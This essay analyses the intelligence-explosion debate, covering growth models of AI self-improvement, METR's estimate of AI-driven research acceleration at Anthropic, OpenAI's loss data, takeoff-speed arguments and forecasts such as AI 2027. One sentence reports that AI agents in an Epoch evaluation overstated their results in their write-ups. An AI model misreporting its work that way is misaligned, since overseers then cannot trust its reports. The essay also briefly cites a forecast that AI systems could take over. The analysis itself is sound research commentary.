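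Chalmers thinks gains are more likely to grow than shrink. In his example, Alan Turing was only modestly more intelligent than an average person, yet he could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes two good objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The example comes from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. It also confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent and still couldn't have designed a computer.

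Chalmers shows that the argument needs only some ability, such as programming, that makes a system better at building systems with more of that ability. It does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. Other abilities might not improve along with the first, a possibility Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle. For example, a machine could get explosively better at programming but gain little skill at running a hospital or negotiating peace.

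Defeaters are conditions that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create more intelligent systems. Some are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others concern motivation: people might lose interest in building AI+ or prohibit it, and AI+ systems might decide that creating successors is against their interests. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely reason for the sequence to stop. He reports that cadets and staff he spoke with at West Point, the American military academy, thought the government would not ban AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

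### When a self-improvement loop speeds up

Economists have a standard equation for innovation that makes the proportionality thesis precise. Applied to AI software, it reads:

dA/dt = c·I^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency (how much a developer can get out of a given amount of computing), I is research input, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research input helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If they duplicate one another's work, λ is lower. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

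Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c·I^λ·A^(−β). If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays constant, this rate falls as software improves. Steady growth therefore requires more and more research, with each doubling of I producing λ/β doublings of A. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, r.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so I grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of I gives:

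dA/dt = c·A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now c·A^(λ−β), which rises with A when λ > β, or equivalently when r > 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

In an example where λ = 1 and the first doubling takes six months, a β of 0.8 gives an r of 1.25, and each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before. If β is instead 1.25, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the one before.

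| Improvement in software | Years needed, r = 1.25 | Years needed, r = 1 | Years needed, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 32 times | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| about 1,000 times | 2.9 | 5 | 12.3 |
| about 1 million times | 3.6 | 10 | 82 |
| no finite value | 3.9 | never | never |

A small change in β therefore determines whether a millionfold improvement takes under four years or most of a lifetime. In the "speed explosion" that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985, each doubling takes half as long as the last. This is an extreme case of the same equation, in which β is zero and ideas never get harder to find.

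The acceleration in the r = 1.25 case has to stop before year 3.9, because no program can be infinitely efficient. Every task needs some minimum of computation, and as software approaches it, further improvements become scarce, β rises and r drops below 1. Training also takes time. The tenth doubling in this example lasts about 52 days and the twentieth about 13, so a developer whose training runs take three months couldn't keep up without making them much smaller. The loop would then produce a finite burst of progress, and the important question is how large it would be.

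Software could also improve quickly when r = 0.8, even though each doubling would take longer than the last. Handing research over to machines could add a huge number of researchers at once, which would shorten the first doubling. If that doubling took one month instead of six, software would improve a thousandfold in about two years.

### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad accepts that machines may approach human intelligence and disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Keeping Moore's law going took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Replacing human researchers with machines would not help, he argues, because the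 remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who is looking for them.

The objection that ideas get harder to find is correct, but the equation already allows for it. Any β above zero means that ideas get harder to find, and the loop can still accelerate if β is smaller than λ. Moore's law illustrates this. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, while research increased eighteenfold, or about four doublings. That puts r at roughly 5, far above the threshold. Chip progress would not necessarily have exploded if chips had done the research, since doubling the transistors on a chip doesn't double the research it can do, and factories take years to build. But an industry's research productivity can fall sharply while its returns remain high enough for a loop to accelerate. Returns appear much lower for drugs, so it matters whether AI software more closely resembles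 chips or drugs.

Thorstad's more persuasive point is that the growth has to last. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and found that it became infinite on 13 November 2026. The curve described the past well, and population kept growing fast for some years. Then birth rates fell, and the date passed with a little over eight billion people alive. An accelerating trend in AI could end the same way, after a few doublings or many.

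He adds that a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence. This objection is reasonable for a predicted thousandfold leap within days, but less persuasive against a forecast of a few years of faster progress, which would need r to be above 1 only for a while.

### Experiments and other bottlenecks

The equation also assumes that research input rises in proportion to the number of AI researchers, which is doubtful. AI researchers run on chips and also need chips for experiments, and the stock is fixed. If experiments already fill a laboratory's computers, a thousand more researchers may just have to wait to test their ideas.

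Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental computing. They fitted two versions of a production function to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the baseline version, researchers can readily make up for scarce computing, which would allow an explosion on fixed hardware. In the other version, which accounts for the growing size of the models that laboratories experiment on, they hardly can, and this would probably prevent such an explosion. Data from four companies over ten years are too limited to choose between the two versions.

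Even without experiments, a single slow step can hold back everything else. Thorstad points out that eliminating nine-tenths of a program's running time makes it only ten times faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the same reasoning to training. If training requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient, total efficiency less than doubles. Progress would speed up temporarily, then stall unless AI also learned to improve the other process. They call this a "growth spurt" and think such spurts are likely, since AI will probably help most where results are easy to check.

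Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The first robot can pick many apples, but adding more of the same robots won't clear the upper branches. AI agents now contribute to frontier research on their own, but so far they have made the easier discoveries. For a feedback loop to occur, their research must lead to more capable agents that can make the harder ones.

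Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that gains in coding will carry over to the rest of AI research. Much recent progress comes from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check automatically, which works well for code and mathematics. Salvaggio argues that choosing research questions and abandoning failed approaches don't come with such a check. This is Chalmers's correlation obstacle within AI research. It may delay full automation considerably, but it doesn't rule out a training signal for research judgement, and better coding agents could help people find one.

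Automation may also overcome bottlenecks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that feed one another, with higher output funding more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of research in other sectors leads to a mathematical singularity within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The argument depends heavily on that condition, since by a bottleneck sceptics mean a task that nobody can automate.

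### The choice of axes

Some sceptics argue from growth curves. Thorstad cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, where exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains in performance. He infers that exponential growth in intelligence would need faster-than-exponential growth in computing. In September 2026 the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam also used curve fits to argue against an explosion, and drew the objection that his choice of axes assumed his conclusion. He had already argued in 2014 that self-improvement slows down if designing better minds gets harder faster than the designers improve.

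The complaint about axes doesn't apply only to Naam. Chalmers had noted that if the argument for an explosion works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. In chess, for example, a 400-point Elo advantage means odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point advantage means about a hundred to one. Steady gains in Elo are therefore exponential gains in the odds of winning, so Thorstad's chess example looks linear if the vertical axis shows Elo and explosive if it shows odds.

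The apparent size of a gain also depends on the scale used with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining many tests of AI models. In the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, a tenfold increase in effective computing adds about 15 points to the index. If capability is the exponential of the index, as in their model, the same increase multiplies capability by about three million. Neither figure is enough to determine whether AI will speed up its own development.

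One can avoid the problem by leaving intelligence out of the final answer. The loop depends on how much faster research goes after software improves by a given amount, and Cunningham and colleagues show that this speedup is the same whatever scale is used to measure capability as an intermediate step.

### Estimates of the loop's strength

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their ranges include values on both sides of 1, with much of the probability above it, but they consider the underlying data on research inputs and results very poor. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought reached a similar position in 2025, with a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6 and a middle value of 1.2. They also let r decline as software approaches its limits. They estimated a chance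 of about 60% that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and only about 20% that it would compress more than ten. These judgements rest on uncertain inputs, but they show that supporters of the idea have included diminishing returns and still expect a large effect.

Cunningham and colleagues, who published the first version of their paper in July 2026, ask how strong the loop is with today's mixture of people and machines. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research and others only for fully autonomous progress. What they look for is a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training computing. It occurs when this product is greater than 1:

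returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to software efficiency

The calculation uses a value of 1 for the returns, because software efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The response of capability to software is about 6.5 on the exponential form of the Epoch index. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model one point higher on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

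To estimate how close the loop is to this threshold, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came between the two models, productivity rose 9% with each point, a little over half of what the loop needs. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold.

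The gap between the 9% and the threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate by Anson Ho that software efficiency has been improving tenfold a year. Using that instead of threefold, with nothing else changed, raises the returns to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9%. Research inputs may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would raise the threshold again. And an average over 16 points is a poor guide to the latest point if AI helps more as it takes over more of the work, which they think is happening.

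METR (2026), which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published a short commentary by two of its employees who co-wrote the paper. They describe the calibration as a loose first draft. They see many ways an acceleration could stop early but no overwhelming evidence for any of them, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That is a fair reading of the numbers. On the data available in mid-2026, the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself. But it was getting stronger, as later measurements at AI companies also suggest.

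### Fast and slow takeoff

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he argued that a slow takeoff was unlikely. In one of his models, each gain in intelligence makes the next easier, and intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. Thorstad objects that Bostrom drew this pattern from Moore's law by assuming that research effort was constant, when it had risen steeply.

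Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of a fast takeoff. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a critical essay, describes his scenario as a leap within days or hours from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation. He argues partly from human evolution that a modest change in design can bring an enormous change in ability, since human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and built on much the same plan, yet only humans went to the Moon. He also compares the takeoff to a pile of uranium, which does little until it passes its critical point.

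In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that evolution is a poor guide to AI progress because chimpanzees were never under much selection for science, whereas many well-funded companies are trying to make AI useful. He therefore expected a slightly worse AI to be in wide use before anyone builds one that can transform the world. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that adoption might not be so smooth, because regulation and institutional inertia could keep AI from affecting much of the economy until a system arrived that was powerful enough to ignore them. His view of the years before takeoff is therefore closer to the gradualists' view than Christiano's is.

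The growth model supports Christiano's view on speed. Even at the top of Forethought's range, with r at 3.6, λ at 1 and a first doubling of one month, the doublings take about two and a half months in total. A leap within days would require something the model leaves out, such as a single insight that multiplies ability at once. Nobody can rule that out, but Thorstad is right that Bostrom offers little evidence for it.

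Developments since 2018 also look more like Christiano's forecast. More than a billion people use AI, several companies have systems of similar ability, and each generation has been useful before the next arrived. Yudkowsky can fairly reply that a nuclear pile also warms up gradually before it reaches its critical point, so gradual progress so far doesn't prove that later progress will be gradual.

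Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be much faster than current economic growth. He defined it as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas world output now grows by about 3% a year and doubles in a little over two decades. In Bostrom's terms, Christiano's slow takeoff would be a moderate one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects of AI to take decades, so it would refute their forecast almost as thoroughly as Yudkowsky's fast takeoff would.

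## Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The mid-2026 estimate that placed the self-improvement loop below its threshold relied on public benchmark scores and a survey of Anthropic's staff. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have released some internal data, and METR has spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic from the inside. Progress seems to have sped up, but it is less clear how much of the speedup comes from AI and whether it will compound.

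### METR's assessment of Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), most of a METR team that investigated Anthropic concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or three times as fast. The investigators were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and their combined hours equaled about two and a half full-time jobs. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, but did not try the unreleased models themselves.

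The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of the company's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The real uncertainty is wider. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices, such as its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

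When every developer's models are included, the figure drops to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understate what its models could do, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make 1.4 the less reliable figure.

A thread begun in 2024 on the forum LessWrong, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's pace of progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn through trial and reward to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's pace did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same training method a year later. This would explain why the industry as a whole accelerated less than Anthropic did.

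METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. But it guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and it is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

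Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could report its main conclusions freely, but readers have to rely on its judgement for the reasons behind them. It counts in METR's favour that its staff had not expected this result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was surprised by how much it had surprised them, and notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

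AI has therefore probably sped up research at Anthropic substantially, but "twice" is a rough central estimate and the 80% is informed opinion. Whether the speedup has reached a factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In a public document in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

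### How much faster the researchers would have to be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why, if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up individual researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra is a METR researcher but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

Developers improve their models by using more training computing and by finding better methods. The effects multiply, so their growth rates add:

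growth in effective computing = growth in training computing + growth in software efficiency

Suppose training compute and software efficiency each contribute half of normal progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software efficiency has to grow three times as fast as usual to double the overall rate of progress. If software normally contributes two-thirds, it has to grow two and a half times as fast.

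Researchers also need computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

speed of software research = √(labour × experimental computing)

Tripling the speed with no extra experimental computing then takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates a range of about four to nine times, allowing for uncertainty about the acceleration and its causes. Faster research also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so after several months the speed-up has to be larger, perhaps tenfold. By this Cotra means that each researcher would do ten days of work in each calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would help much less.

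In October, Anthropic staff answered informal Slack polls with emoji reactions. On average, they reported that the best internal model had sped up their own work about twelvefold. METR considered this weak evidence.

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts these numbers, after at first largely accepting the METR findings. Under the research model Tadepalli uses, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier AI. Few of its researchers would probably agree to that. OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question in a survey for *Research acceleration* (2026). By Tadepalli's account, the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's computing, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. That implies a speed-up of about 1.3, which would raise overall progress by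 only 10 to 12%.

The OpenAI respondents compared two AI models, so their answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. Tadepalli accepts that the true speed-up is larger than 1.3. But GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and most of the acceleration attributed to AI supposedly came later. The two companies may differ, or people may answer very differently when asked for a multiple than when asked what they would sacrifice. Either way, the tenfold figure seems unreliable.

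Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic has been running many more experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing but not in experimental computing. In the square-root formula above, doubling experimental computing relative to the old trend would cut the labour speed-up needed from nine to 4.5. Anthropic would have good reason to buy more chips, because researchers who can set up an experiment in an afternoon can use more of them. Some of the extra experiments would then be an indirect effect of AI. But this kind of acceleration can't continue through software alone, because it keeps requiring more chips.

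Controlled trials should give better answers than surveys, but they have become hard to run. METR's first trial, in early 2025, found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower, although the programmers thought the tools had made them faster. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the follow-up trial produced no reliable result, mainly because more and more programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Those who refused were probably the people who gain most from AI.

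METR later compared two AI models in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. The Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up between models released about four months apart. This was a pilot on a single task with a clear measure of success, so the 1.8 figure can't be applied to research as a whole.

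### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI's data concern an earlier stage of development, pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gives the correct next piece of text a probability p, the loss on that piece is −ln p. The average loss over a document is also called log-perplexity. A loss of 0.69 means the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

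*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use such figures to agree on shared safety limits. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the amount of computing and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

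The sevenfold figure depends heavily on how little scores improved before 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Catching up this way would produce the same bend in the curve without any help from AI. The measurement is also open to doubt because the set of test code is small and OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces, which can affect the score.

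Loss is an incomplete guide to ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, the training by trial and reward that follows pretraining. Conversely, OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend in 2026, but broader capability indexes did not. One hypothesis, from a METR research note summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use extra output when working on a problem.

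Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. This supports the idea of a software-driven explosion, since better methods can evidently improve models a great deal without ever larger training runs. But Kaplan also called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits the view that computing for experiments will be a bottleneck. The loss curve also doesn't show whether people or AI systems found the better methods.

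### What models discover without people

Epoch AI tested this more directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation in which AI agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

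The test is demanding because it compares the agents with one successful paper, and most human projects don't produce a method that good either. It also covers only one discovery, and the companies have stronger models in house. Still, Fable 5 found almost nothing when it had to come up with a new method alone, although it nearly halved the time people needed to speed up a script. AI can therefore speed up research considerably while people still supply most of the important ideas, which is also how METR describes the work at Anthropic.

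### AI 2027 and the revised forecasts

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional company automates its own research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. They later moved their forecasts back. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, whose timelines were the shortest on the team, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. That milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

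The METR assessment brought the predicted date forward again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's doubling and the guess that AI caused 80% of it. They conclude that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast, which they estimate is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

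They reached the 2027 date by several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each capability point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
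| Use Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Run their full model and keep only the futures that match the METR figure | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because most of them rely on Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it. If Anthropic's acceleration turns out to be smaller or to have a cause other than AI, several rows of the table will need to be revised.

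The last method runs the full model many times with different assumptions. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, AI sped up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026 in fewer than 4% of the simulated futures. Lifland and colleagues kept only those futures and checked when each reached a superhuman AI researcher. In these futures, AI usually already matched the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. When the team also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the forecast moved later.

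They don't yet know why such futures were so rare in their model, but they suspect some of its parameters and parts of its structure, including how it treats AI that is close to automating coding. Another clue is that each extra capability point must recently have started to speed up research more than before.

A reader could also respond to the 4% by trusting the measurement less. Suppose METR's findings are ten times as likely if the true speed-up is at least 1.7 as they are if it is lower. A prior probability of 4% would then rise to about 29%, well below the near-certainty that the filter assumes. If the AI Futures team answered that the model was wrong and deserves little weight, that would also be a reason to distrust the February 2027 date it produces after filtering.

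Other forecasters moved in the same direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. The article also reports that Paul Christiano, who in 2018 argued for a gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon. Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, though Mowshowitz gives no probability for this. Christiano wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better.

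### From automated research to superintelligence

Tadepalli's main objection, a version of Chalmers's correlation obstacle, is that AI could become superhuman at AI research without beating top experts at nearly everything else. This objection does not depend on how fast Anthropic is moving. People who expect a long delay between the two usually think that developers will lack data and feedback for the other skills. For instance, it can take a long time to find out whether a legal strategy was good, and there are few examples to learn from. METR studied progress on well-specified tasks, so its findings are weak evidence about how long the delay would be.

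Mowshowitz argues that the delay will be short because once AI can do AI research better than people can, companies will quickly use it to build AI that is better at everything else. That could happen if the AI doing the research finds ways for models to learn from much less data, but it is less likely if the missing data can only be gathered slowly, through experience in the world. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but doesn't claim to have shown that it exists.

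In a September 2026 note on Anthropic's automation chart, Narayanan drew related distinctions among delegating tasks to AI, automating them, making faster progress and setting off an intelligence explosion. Forecasters can easily blur these distinctions when they extend the chart. The writer Benjamin Todd, for example, extrapolated that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the research would be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

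A researcher who delegates an experiment to AI may still choose it, check the code and interpret the result. The task is fully automated only when no human needs to do any of this. Even then, the experiment may take just as long to run, and overall progress speeds up only if the task was holding it back. For an intelligence explosion, the cycle of AI improving AI would also have to keep accelerating without outside help. Delegation is now routine at the leading companies, and METR's findings make faster progress likely. The evidence for full automation is much weaker, as Epoch's test shows, and nobody has yet measured an intelligence explosion.

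### What to watch in 2027

The most informative measurement will be the slope of Anthropic's capability scores. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads METR's new trend as about 29 points a year, which implies roughly 15 a year before. The slope should rise well above 29 if a feedback loop is strengthening, but the scores should stay near the present trend line if Anthropic got a one-time benefit from reasoning training. A steady slope would count against the forecasts of an explosion in 2027. AI's contribution could still be growing in that case, since Cotra argues that researchers need ever more help just to keep up the new pace.

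OpenAI's loss curve offers a separate check. If gw is right that the company was catching up, the decline should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and spare computing. Catching up would be a poor explanation for another year of decline at 0.156 or faster without a matching surge in computing. Companies could also settle much of Tadepalli's dispute with METR by publishing how much computing they use for experiments.

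Epoch could repeat its test with new human discoveries that the models have not seen. If scores rose from 15% to near 100% across several discoveries, that would be strong evidence that AI can do research without people. Progress on work that computers can't easily grade, such as management or long legal disputes, would then show whether those abilities carry over. If AI research advances quickly while this other work improves slowly, Tadepalli's distinction will have been very important.

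The forecast dates will be harder to judge if developers deliberately slow down. Lifland and colleagues assume they won't, but Christiano is asking them to. A year without a superhuman AI researcher would count against the forecast only if companies had kept trying to build one.

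## Machine capability on tests and at work

In 2026 AI systems helped to prove some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, yet none could do a small research institute's everyday work to the standard it expects of its staff. People who expect a singularity usually cite the proofs, and gradualists cite the failures at work. Both describe their evidence as showing what AI is capable of, but "capability" can mean four things:

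- the ceiling, or the best result a system can reach, even if it needs many attempts
- reliability, or how consistently it gets a task right
- usefulness in a job, or how much work an employer can hand over without someone having to redo it
- power to change the world, which also depends on what people allow the system to do and how they respond

A system can be strong in one of these and weak in another, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish power from capability.

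### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. The AI Futures Project called the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has assembled more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can grade automatically. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success, p, to the human time, t. The curve can be written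 as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% horizon, because p is one half when t = h, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × 4^(−1/b). If b is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon has an 80% horizon of three hours and a 99% horizon of about seven minutes. An employer who can't tolerate mistakes would care much more about the 99% horizon than the 50% horizon, but METR does not report 99% horizons, since it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure them.

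A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. The 50% success rate at that length is also an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

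The frontier horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Growth has been faster since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues cited by the philosopher Dan Williams, puts the doubling time since then at three to four months. Doubling every three and a half months multiplies the horizon by nearly 11 in a year, compared with 3.3 for a seven-month doubling. Early in 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of companies' computing. The November figure shows no sign of a slowdown, but it is an average since 2024 and would take a while to reveal one.

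The horizons of the latest models are very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had too few long tasks, and by January METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks.

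The growth rate is better established. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If METR overestimates every human time by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, but the growth rate stays the same. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error changed with task length, for instance because METR gave its harder tasks to better people. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

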